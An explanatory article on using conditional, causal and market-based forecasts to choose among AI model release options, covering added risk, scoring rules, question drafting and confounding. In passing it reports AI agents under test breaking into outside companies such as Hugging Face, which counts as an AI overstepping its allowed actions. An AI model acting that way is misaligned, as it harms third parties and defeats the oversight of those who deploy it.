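# Conditional forecasts for choosing among AI deployment options

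## What conditional forecasts for decisions are

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if some event or choice occurs. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 70% probability that traffic on the ring road will double if the city closes the bridge. Decision-makers can ask for a forecast for each option and compare them before acting. AI developers face this kind of decision whenever a new model is ready, as do regulators with a say in its release.

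Take a developer that has finished training a model much better than its predecessors at finding security holes in software. It is weighing four options, an option being one of the courses of action open to the decision maker:

- full release, so that anyone can use the model
- restricted access, for customers whom the developer has vetted
- a three-month delay for further testing and repairs, followed by full release
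- no release, so that nobody outside the company gets to use it

The last of these is a realistic option. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that some staff fear certain models are too powerful ever to release. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

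For every option, the developer wants to know how likely a serious harm is and how much good the model would do. Other questions matter more for some options than for others. Restricted access is less useful if the vetted customers let others use the model. A delay makes sense if three months of testing would find a problem the developer can fix, but less sense if a rival will release a comparable model in the meantime. If the developer is considering no release, it needs to know what the public would lose and whether the harm would happen anyway.

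### Added risk and the baseline

Suppose the harm is a cyberattack that does at least $1 billion of damage within twelve months of the decision and in which an AI model (this one or another) plays a substantial part. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Probability of the attack | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 5.0% | 2.0 points |
| Three-month delay, then full release | 4.2% | 1.2 points |
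| Restricted access | 3.5% | 0.5 points |
| No release | 3.0% | baseline |

The baseline option here is no release, and the other three options are compared with it. An option's added risk is the probability of the harm under that option minus its probability under the baseline option, so full release adds 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 percentage points. Companies usually call added risk "marginal risk".

The baseline risk is above zero because attackers have other models, thieves may steal this one, and the developer's own staff may keep using it. Scripps News notes that models have already breached other companies during testing. A developer that attributed the whole 5% to release would overstate the risk that releasing the model adds by a factor of two and a half.

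In the row for the delay, the model is public for only nine of the twelve months. If the danger builds up evenly over time, the shorter exposure alone lowers the added risk from 2.0 points to 1.5, and only the remaining 0.3 points of the reduction reflect what the forecasters expect from the extra testing.

A different baseline would change every figure in the last column. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. The table uses a post-AI baseline, since other companies' models stay on the market in every row. That is the right comparison for a developer choosing among its own options,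 but it can hide a gradual increase in risk, because ten models in a row could each add half a point without any single release looking alarming.

### Why an ordinary forecast does not settle the choice

The developer could instead put one plain question to the forecasters: will there be such an attack in the next twelve months? Their answer would have to allow for all four branches, a branch being the course of events that follows if the developer takes a given option. Say they think full release 60% likely, restricted access 25%, the delay 10% and no release 5%. Their overall probability is then

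0.60 × 5.0% + 0.25 × 3.5% + 0.10 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 3.0% ≈ 4.4%.

The developer cannot work out the four numbers behind the 4.4% from that figure alone. Forecasters who thought the model would mostly help defenders might put the chance of the attack at 4.2% under full release, 4.6% under restricted access, 4.5% with the delay and 6.5% with no release. With the same weights, their overall figure is also 4.4%. The two groups therefore agree on the unconditional question, even though only the first group's numbers favour keeping the model back. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the forecasting company FutureSearch likewise calls the unconditional forecast a blend that is less informative than its branches.

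The weights are themselves a problem because they are the forecasters' guesses about what the developer will do, and the developer doesn't need those guesses.

An unconditional forecast can also influence the decision it depends on. If forecasters expect full release and give a high probability of harm, the developer may respond by withholding the model, which makes the forecast out of date. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions instead. This solves most of the problem, because a probability that already supposes full release does not change when the developer decides against it. However, a worrying forecast for full release might still lead the developer to release the model with closer monitoring, making full release safer than the forecasters assumed.

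### Conditional and causal forecasts

Asking for a separate probability for each option avoids blending the options into one forecast, but the difference between two of these probabilities may not measure the effect of choosing one option over the other.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, for the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model answered about 62% if the United States legislated a pause on training frontier models before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. In its written reasoning, it gave such a law a 1.5% chance and argued that if the law did pass, it would almost certainly be because a great shock had just occurred, and that shock would also have caused the damage. The model was therefore not predicting that a pause would make a catastrophe nearly eight times as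 likely.

A legislator needs a causal forecast, which is the probability of the outcome if the decision maker took the option, ignoring any evidence the choice gives about the conditions that led to it. For the pause, that probability could well be below 8%, even though the 62% may be sound as a conditional forecast.

A decision-focused conditional forecast is a set of conditional forecasts, one for each option, worded so that a reader can take the differences between them as effects of the choice. FutureSearch sells a version called "decision forecasts" and lists four conditions for it: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is close, and it is hard to reverse. The company designed the method with grantmaking in mind, where money does not come back once it is paid out. A model release meets the conditions less fully. A developer cannot recall a model's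 weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after publishing them, but it can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers. A board or a regulator may also share in the decision, so it may not belong to one person. FutureSearch says that its approach is based on practice, not theory, and that it has not fixed the legislation example.

A forecast for only one branch can also be useful. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasting systems read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes. These systems would continually estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster given deployment, and a high estimate would trigger regulatory oversight. Abaluck grants that forecasts of how the risk would change under different responses are in principle more relevant to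 a decision, but he uses a single branch because those forecasts would depend heavily on the details of the response. In his proposal, a high probability shows that regulators should act but not how. His concern about details matters less when the decision maker has already specified the options, as the developer here has.

### Grading a probability

Anyone who commissions forecasts also needs a way to grade them, and careless grading invites dishonest answers. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, had this worry about rain forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters found it easier to study the marking system than the weather. The remedy he put forward is now known as the Brier score. Take the probability the forecaster gave to each possible result, subtract 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the others, square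 the differences and add them up. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For a forecaster who gave the cyberattack 5%, and so gave 95% to no attack, the score in a year without an attack is

(0.05 − 0)² + (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005.

If the attack had happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.805. Many later users keep only the term for the event itself, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1.

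A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts had an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a formula for grading probabilities under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the true belief is the only report that does this well. A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. On the 0-to-1 scale, someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of

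*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is smallest, at zero, when *r* equals *p*.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the result, without squaring, the expected penalty would be *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*). For any *p* below one half, reporting zero would minimize that penalty, so a forecaster who believed there was a 5% chance of disaster would have a reason to report zero.

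Even the Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to report their true beliefs about rare events. Someone who believes 5% but reports 3% worsens their expected score by only (0.03 − 0.05)² = 0.0004, although in the example above those two percentage points are the entire added risk of full release.

### Decision markets

Betting is another way to reward accuracy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A decision market is a set of such markets, one for each option, whose prices inform the choice. The developer in the example would open four. In the market for full release, a contract pays $1 if the cyberattack happens, and if the developer takes any other option the market cancels all trades and returns the money. A trader who pays a price *q* for the contract therefore expects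 to gain

P(full release) × [P(attack, given full release) − *q*].

That is zero exactly when *q* equals the conditional probability, no matter how likely the release is. So a price of 5 cents means a 5% chance of an attack given full release, and the developer can compare it with the prices in the other three markets.

The idea comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who published it on a web page, *Policy Markets*, on 25 April 1996. His example was that year's American presidential election. One market would take bets on war that were cancelled if Bill Clinton lost, and another would take bets that were cancelled if he won. The difference between the two prices would estimate whether electing him made war more likely. Hanson also described a version without refunds, using assets that pay out only if particular combinations of events occur. If an asset that pays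 $1 if there is "full release and attack" trades at 3 cents, and one that pays $1 if there is "full release" trades at 60 cents, the ratio again gives a 5% chance of an attack given full release. *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026) describes the proposal as combining two familiar ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific decision.

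He soon applied the idea to government under the name futarchy. His short manifesto, *Futarchy*, proposes that citizens "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting markets clearly estimated that it would raise that measure. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) develops the scheme through three scenarios and thirty-three design issues. Futarchy thus includes a decision rule, a stated procedure for choosing an option based on the forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes every decision market as having two components, conditional markets and a decision rule. A developer could adopt a much more modest rule, such as "take the most open option whose added risk is below one point". In the table, this rule would select restricted access.

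Hanson's case for trusting the prices relies on evidence from other kinds of markets. The successes that the manifesto cites include racetrack odds, orange juice futures that improved on official weather forecasts, and bets on Hewlett-Packard's printer sales. None of those markets had to estimate the consequences of an option that someone then rejected. Hanson told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) that most prediction markets produced unconditional predictions, and by his account trials of decision markets have begun only in the last few years. Critics doubt that the prices measure the effects of decisions at all, and Hanson concedes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that they are biased when news can arrive between the price and the decision.

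### Three difficulties

A decision maker has to be able to read the forecasts as effects of the options, whether they come from a market or a panel of forecasters. The developer will choose partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see, such as its own safety tests. A forecaster who supposes "no release" may infer that the tests went badly and that similar models elsewhere are dangerous too, and so forecast a 6% chance of the attack if the developer does not release. Releasing would then seem to make the world safer. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises because the state of the technology influences both which option the developer takes and what happens afterwards.

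Benefits and harms also come in different units. If a deployment raises the chance of a $1 billion loss by two percentage points, it adds $20 million in expected losses, which the developer can compare with revenue. The developer has no similarly easy way to weigh deaths in an epidemic against faster medical research, or a small chance of catastrophe against a near-certain convenience for millions of people. The gains and losses do not fall on the same people either. Abaluck wants an outside regulator because companies do not fully bear the harm they may do to society.

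The developer can carry out only one of the options. If it restricts access, the 3.5% forecast can be checked against what happens, but not the 5.0%, the 4.2% or the 3.0%. The half point of added risk from restricting access is the difference between the 3.5% and the untested 3.0%, so no later event can show directly whether it was right. Forecasters know this in advance, so they have little reason to work hard on forecasts for options they expect the developer to reject. If their forecasts help determine which option the developer chooses, the proviso in the definition of a proper scoring rule may also fail, and a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting a probability to influence the choice.

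## Writing the forecast questions for a release decision

The question writer first specifies who will decide and when. Suppose the board of the developer in the example votes on 1 February 2027. The period for every outcome starts on that date, and forecasters can use it to judge how much the board will know when it votes. The board's vote also defines each branch. If the board votes for full release and the company withdraws the model three weeks later, the withdrawal is part of the full-release branch, because the board can't choose a release in which nothing goes wrong.

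### Describing the options

The names of the four options are too vague to use in forecast questions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described a plan to release OpenAI's Astra model broadly while keeping its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. One forecaster might count that as full release and another as restricted access. Each option therefore needs a description of who can use which functions, which requests the model refuses, what the developer monitors and whether the weights leave the developer's servers.

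A useful rule is to specify whatever the board controls and leave everything else to the forecasters. For example, the board can promise to vet customers, so the question should describe the vetting. The question shouldn't tell forecasters to assume that no rival will release a similar model in April, because the board can't control that.

If the board delays the release for three months of testing, it will then have to decide whether to go ahead. The description of the delay option should give the planned release date and let forecasters account for a possible cancellation.

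### Choosing the harm and the benefit

Abaluck proposes that regulators act on high forecasts. He wants each question to be as precise as a contract on the prediction markets Polymarket or Kalshi, and he lists five components that every question must specify, using a hypothetical OpenAI model called GPT-7 as the example.

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 with general access for outside software, and without enhanced biosecurity safeguards such as customer screening |
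| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | By 1 June 2029 |
| Geographic scope | Worldwide |
| Model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 was a "substantial contributing factor" |

The list works well as a checklist, but a release decision needs two changes. First, the period for counting harm should start on the date of the vote. The example allows deployment at any time before June 2028, so a model deployed that January would have seventeen months to cause harm, while one deployed at the end of May would have only twelve. Second, the developer should ask the same question about each of the four options, changing only the option, because the example covers only one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) is about such differences between courses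 of action. One language model drafted its questions from the research plans behind 39 papers, and another checked them for consistency, duplicates, units and clarity. Each question had to identify an intervention or a contrast between treatments.

The causal role is the hardest component to settle. A but-for cause is one without which the event would not have happened, so anyone applying that test to GPT-7 has to judge what the attackers would have done without it, such as using another model or a textbook. "Substantial contributing factor" is a looser test, but people can disagree about how much help is substantial. The evidence may also be missing, since a developer has no record of how a model is used when people run it on their own computers.

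Asking for the total risk of an attack under every option largely avoids the need to judge which attacks would have happened anyway, because comparing the options already accounts for them. Suppose the risk under full release is 5.0%, with 3.5 points from attacks that use the developer's model and 1.5 from attacks that use only other models. With no release, the risk is 3.0%, with 0.2 points from the developer's model, through theft or an accident inside the company, and 2.8 from other models. Counting only attacks that use the developer's model would put the added risk of full release at 3.5 − 0.2 = 3.3 points. The correct figure is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 points, because attackers would have used other models for the remaining 1.3 points of risk if the developer's model had not been released.

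The harm question should therefore count attacks that use any AI model. The developer should appoint a panel before the vote to decide whether AI played a substantial part in each attack, and give it some months after the window closes to finish its investigations. Counting all attacks, whether or not they used AI, would make this judgment unnecessary, but forecasters would then have to find a small difference between four larger numbers.

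Forecast questions need to define the benefit just as carefully. Revenue and user numbers are easy to count, but they measure use rather than benefit. For a model that finds security holes, a better measure is the number of serious flaws that programmers repair, provided the repairs reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Counting fixes when they are written would record a benefit just when users are most exposed, so the question should count a fix only once users have it.

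### Thresholds and horizons

A threshold has to be high enough to matter and low enough for forecasters to tell the options apart. If the threshold is a million deaths, many forecasters will give every option a tiny probability, and the differences between options will be even smaller.

A forecast question should also measure the harm itself. In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop that turned policy proposals into forecasting questions. They defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to make a public statement of concern. Anyone can check whether such a statement exists, but a release that made politicians more nervous could raise the probability of a statement without making a disaster more likely.

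Companies' own danger levels have a similar weakness. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI itself judges what counts as "many" and "hardened." At first it could not rule out that Astra met the standard. After more testing, which is described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra did. The answer to a question about when a rival will reach that level would therefore depend partly on when the rival announces it.

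The forecasts for all four options need to cover the same window. The delayed model would be public for only nine months of a twelve-month window, so a second window of twenty-four months is worth adding. If the delay's advantage shrinks over the longer window, much of that advantage came from postponing the risk.

### What happens if the developer releases nothing

The no-release baseline needs as full a description as the other options. Without one, some forecasters will assume that not releasing the model carries zero risk, and others will assume that many rival models are available.

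Rivals may release something similar within weeks, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, will eventually catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. In October 2026 it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Before that, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for an earlier group of open-weight models.

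General estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

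For the model in the example, a lag of six to seven months is the best starting point because that estimate comes from cyber tasks. If the model is level with the best closed models on the day of the vote, an open-weight equivalent would arrive around August 2027, and attackers would have it for five or six of the twelve months. With a four-month lag, they would have it for eight months. Withholding the model might lengthen the lag, since rivals can't train their systems on the outputs of a model they can't use. Forecasters should be free to disagree with any of this, but they should write down the lag they assumed.

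The model can also do harm from inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model played a key role and that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later. The baseline should therefore state whether staff will keep using the model, for what work, and who will monitor it.

Thieves might also copy the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, among the company's internal protections. If the developer would adopt such measures only before a release, the description should also include that, because the model would then be easier to steal if it were not released.

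Finally, the "no release" option needs an end date. A developer that withholds a model may release its successor six months later, and the successor could bring most of the same risk.

### Finding intermediate outcomes

A $1 billion attack may never happen, and the board would like earlier evidence of a release's effects. Intermediate outcomes can provide it. These are events that resolve sooner or more often than the harm or benefit the board ultimately cares about, and that carry information about that harm or benefit. The board can also use them to test the forecasters.

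The most fully described method for finding forecast questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a project on the subject from May 2022 to October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

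A conditional tree links a series of nearer events to a distant outcome and shows how much each event would change the probability of that outcome. Building one in an interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and had to raise the probability of extinction a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They then repeated this for two later dates.

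A team of question writers turned the results into 75 questions. One expert described a warning sign in which AI left many people "locked out of control of their own destiny". The finished question replaced this with measurable alternatives, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The writers looked for cases where a question would resolve yes or no for the wrong reason and adjusted thresholds that made either answer too certain.

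Eight superforecasters then gave quick forecasts on all 75 questions, at about a minute each, which helped the researchers choose thirteen for closer study. They ranked questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer. Write *U* for the final outcome and *c* for the intermediate one. The value is

P(*c*) × D[P(*U* given *c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × D[P(*U* given not *c*), P(*U*)],

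where D measures the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Dividing by the value of learning *U* itself gives the share of the uncertainty that the question would remove on average.

A forecaster might put the risk of a $1 billion attack under full release at 5%. They might also see a 30% chance of a smaller AI-assisted attack within six months, which would raise their forecast to 9%, and a 1% chance that a foreign government steals the weights in the first month, which would raise it to 30%. Learning whether the smaller attack happened would remove 3.3% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 1.7% for the theft, even though news of a theft would be far more alarming. Ranking questions this way is useful because interviewees in the study tended to propose dramatic, improbable events.

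McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The platforms' questions were fairly easy to beat, since platforms don't select questions for this purpose. The comparison also rested on seven or eight superforecasters, all sceptical of extinction from AI, who were predicting how they would change their own minds. With so few forecasters, one person could change the results a great deal. For example, one gave the disempowerment question a 0.5% chance of a yes, but said that a yes would raise their probability of extinction a hundredfold. The study is decent evidence that structured interviews produce better candidate questions,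 but it only weakly supports any ranking of those questions.

A developer should also interview both people who are worried about AI and sceptics, or the warning signs it collects will not persuade some of its board. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that worried people learned most from questions about alignment research, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or demonstrations of harm.

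The ranking can miss events that matter for choosing among options. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can find informative questions, points out that measures based on uncertainty and measures based on decision quality can rank the same questions differently. Suppose an open-weight model matches the developer's. The risk under full release might stay at 5.0%, so the event would score zero under that option. But the risk without release might rise from 3.0% to 4.5%, which would cut the added risk of release from 2.0 percentage points to 0.5 and could change the board's choice. Intermediate outcomes therefore need a forecast under every option, including no release.

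### A complete question set

The options for the example could read as follows.

| Option | What the board approves on 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can use the model on the developer's servers. It refuses to attack systems that the user has not shown they own, and the developer monitors use. |
| Restricted access | Up to 200 organisations that pass identity checks can use the model to test their own software. They may not share access, and the developer keeps full logs. |
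| Three-month delay | Nobody outside has access except two external testing teams. Full release, with any repairs, follows on 1 May 2027 unless the board cancels it. |
| No release | Nobody outside has access before 1 February 2029. Staff use the model for research on isolated computers with constant monitoring. The developer may release later models. |

The weights stay on the developer's servers under every option, and the protections against theft are the same. For each option, forecasters answer seven questions:

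1. What is the probability that a cyberattack beginning before 1 February 2028 does at least $1 billion of damage worldwide, with an AI model, this one or another, playing a substantial part? A panel of three outside investigators decides by 1 August 2028.
2. What is the probability of such an attack beginning before 1 February 2029, with a decision by 1 August 2029?
3. For how many serious flaws in 200 named open-source programs will a repair reach users before 1 February 2028?
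4. What is the probability that an AI-assisted attack does at least $50 million of damage before 1 August 2027, by the same panel's judgement?
5. What is the probability that an open-weight model equals the developer's model on a named set of cyber tests before 1 August 2027?
6. What is the probability that the developer or a government confirms, before 1 February 2028, that an outsider has copied the weights?
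7. What is the probability that the model breaks into an outside company's systems before 1 February 2028 without a person having told it to?

Forecasters should also say how a yes to each of questions 4 to 7 would change their answer to question 1. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses a similar format, pairing the extinction question with four of the study's indicators. Seven questions under four options make 28 forecasts. If each takes twenty minutes, the time superforecasters were told to spend on each shortlist question, each person will need over nine hours, so a developer that wants to add a question should consider which one to remove.

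### Common drafting faults

A trial run with two or three forecasters will expose most faults before the full panel starts.

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The option leaves out its safeguards | Forecasters who agree about the technology give very different numbers, and turn out to have pictured different products. |
| The harm must involve the developer's own model | The forecast for no release is close to zero. |
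| The baseline has no description | Notes on no release never mention rivals, theft or use by staff. |
| The options have different windows | An option's advantage disappears when forecasters allow for the number of months covered. |
| The threshold is too high | Every option gets the same tiny probability. |
| The outcome depends on an announcement | Forecasters write about politics or public relations instead of the harm. |
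| The intermediate outcome is too dramatic | Everyone would change their mind if it happened, but nobody expects it to. |
| The conditional question is confusing | Answers contradict each other: 5% for the attack overall, but a 60% chance of a warning sign and 10% for the attack if the sign appears, which already implies at least 6%. |
| The wording lets the choice reveal hidden information (confounding) | Forecasters explain a high risk under no release by saying that the safety tests must have gone badly. |

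## Separating what an option causes from what it signals

A conditional forecast can mix the effects of a choice with what the choice signals about the circumstances behind it. In FutureSearch's example, Claude Opus 5 gave forecasts of 62% and 8% for an AI disaster because it expected a law pausing AI training to follow a major shock.

A pause with no effect at all could produce the same two forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 70% if there is a shock and 6% if there isn't, whether or not Congress passes the law. Suppose also that the chance of a shock is 87.5% given that the law passes and 3.1% given that it doesn't. The forecasts are then

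0.875 × 70% + 0.125 × 6% = 62% with the law, and

0.031 × 70% + 0.969 × 6% ≈ 8% without it.

Opus 5 gave the law a 1.5% chance, which makes the overall chance of a shock about 4.4%. The causal forecast for both options is therefore 0.044 × 70% + 0.956 × 6% ≈ 8.8%, and the whole 54-point gap comes from the shock.

### A release example in which the ranking reverses

The same thing can happen with a model release. In this hypothetical example, a lab tests a new model and then decides whether to release it. Bad test results also suggest that rivals' models may be unsafe, because the rivals use similar training methods. The results therefore raise the estimated risk of harm even if the lab withholds its own model. The figures in this example are separate from those in the earlier tables.

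| Test results | Probability | Harm if released | Harm if withheld | Chance that the lab releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20% | 11% | 3% | 5% |
| Good | 80% | 1% | 0.5% | 95% |

Releasing the model makes harm more likely in both rows, by eight points after bad tests and by half a point after good ones. Outside forecasters know every figure in the table, but they don't know how the tests went.

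To find the conditional forecast for release, they first need the probability that the lab releases:

0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.01 + 0.76 = 0.77.

The probability that the lab releases and harm follows is

0.01 × 11% + 0.76 × 1% = 0.87%,

and dividing by 0.77 gives a conditional forecast of about 1.1%. For withholding, the same steps are

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23,

0.19 × 3% + 0.04 × 0.5% = 0.59%,

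0.59% ÷ 0.23 ≈ 2.6%.

Withholding the model seems to more than double the risk. The causal forecasts use the same harm figures but keep the chance of bad tests at 20% under both options:

0.20 × 11% + 0.80 × 1% = 3.0% for release, and

0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1.0% for withholding.

Release therefore adds 2.0 points of risk, although the conditional forecasts suggest that it removes nearly a point and a half.

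The error comes from what forecasters infer about the tests. If they assume the lab releases, they put the chance of bad test results at 0.01 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3%. If they assume it withholds, they put it at 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or 83%. The vote can't change results that already exist, so a causal forecast should use the same figure for both options. Anyone commissioning forecasts can check for this error by asking each forecaster how likely bad test results are under each option. If the answers differ, the forecaster is treating the choice as evidence about the results.

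The more closely a lab follows its safety tests, the more misleading its conditional forecasts are. If the lab ignored the tests and tossed a coin, the conditional forecasts would match the causal ones, at 3.0% for release and 1.0% for withholding. If it released after good tests and withheld after bad ones 78% of the time, both conditional forecasts would be 1.7%, and release would seem to add no risk. Above 78%, release would look safer than withholding.

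### The case against decision markets

A decision market has the same fault because it cancels the bets on any option the decision maker rejects. In the example, traders would pay 1.1 cents for a contract that pays $1 if harm follows release, and 2.6 cents for the matching contract on withholding. A trader who paid 3.0 cents for the release contract, based on the causal risk, would lose money on average.

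*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) makes this argument with an imaginary election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. North Korea is threatening a nuclear attack, and the world is in one of seven equally likely states. Kim Jong-un keeps power in four of the states, and an attack happens in two of those four. The election result doesn't affect any of this, so the causal probability of an attack is 2/7 under either candidate. But Clinton wins in three of the seven states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The market prices would imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, and voters who followed them would choose Bush even though electing him wouldn't lower the risk. The error doesn't depend on private information, because everybody in the story knows all the probabilities.

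A similar doubt arose about a real market in 2022. Traders betting with points instead of money put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight (2022) calculated the chance without a declaration from two other prices, 6% for a launch and 5% for a declaration. A launch with a declaration had a probability of 0.05 × 18% = 0.9%, which left 5.1% for a launch without one. The chance of a launch if NATO made no declaration was therefore 5.1% ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.4%. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, thought the no-fly zone itself probably caused the gap, since NATO and Russian planes might clash. However, a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might send tanks too. The prices alone can't separate these explanations.

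Screening also distorts market prices. In another of Dynomight's examples, a blogger considers appeals from banned commenters, but an assistant forwards only those with at least an 80% chance of success. If a market refunds bets on appeals the blogger never reads, traders will price every appeal at 80% or more, even hopeless ones. A safety team would distort a release market in the same way if it sent the board only the models it expected to be safe. The price for harm given release would be low even for a dangerous model, because the board would probably never see it.

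In 2025 Dynomight argued that no payout formula can solve the problem. Suppose an option goes ahead only if its final market price passes some cutoff, and all trades are refunded otherwise. Two traders agree that the option has a 50% chance of going ahead, and that the outcome would then have a probability of 80%. They disagree about the cases where the option is cancelled. If it had gone ahead in those cases, one trader thinks the outcome would have had a probability of 40%, and the other thinks 0%. Their forecasts of the outcome if the option were carried out regardless of price are therefore 60% and 40%. But they win or lose money only when the option goes ahead, and they agree about those cases, so no payout formula gives them a reason to bid differently. The argument assumes that the option never goes ahead when the price is low, so it does not cover a decision maker who sometimes chooses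 at random.

Dynomight gives a counterexample to some readers' reply that a decision maker needs only the right ranking. There are two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on every flip. Coin B gives the same result every time, and the chance that this result is heads is 59%. Each coin has a market on whether it will land heads, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. A day before trading closes, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is.

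Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, ran this as a real market. The site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, reported that coin B quickly rose to about 90%, although coin A had the better chance of heads. The traders were behaving sensibly, because if coin B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. A contract on coin B would therefore pay out almost every time it was not refunded.

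The newsletter objects that people deciding on policy rarely know the odds exactly and rarely arrange for new information to come out just before they choose. The first point matters little, because the bias doesn't depend on exact odds. The second is reasonable for many policies, but a lab that gets its last test results in the week before a vote is in much the same position as Bailey's traders. The newsletter also describes a later test in which a market beat one player 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors. This result provides almost no evidence about confounding, because the player committed to each move before trading on it began, and someone playing at random would win such a series about half the time.

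### Hanson's replies

Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias. He discussed it in a 1999 talk, and the slides for the 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* list it among the potential problems. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the market prices lack.

Hanson's example is a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only the range of possible share values under each choice, while the actual decision depends on the exact values. The traders therefore average the "keep" value over the cases in which the executive stays, and the "dismiss" value over the others. If the two values are correlated in a particular way, the market favours keeping an executive whom the company should dismiss. Hanson designed this as a worst case, and he argues from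 a set of other correlations that the problem is rare. But that survey is weak evidence about AI releases, because a lab deliberately bases its choice on test results that outsiders haven't seen.

Hanson agrees that coin B's price was far too high and that acting on it would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when news arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. In Bailey's market, the news came a day before trading closed, so the final prices were right.

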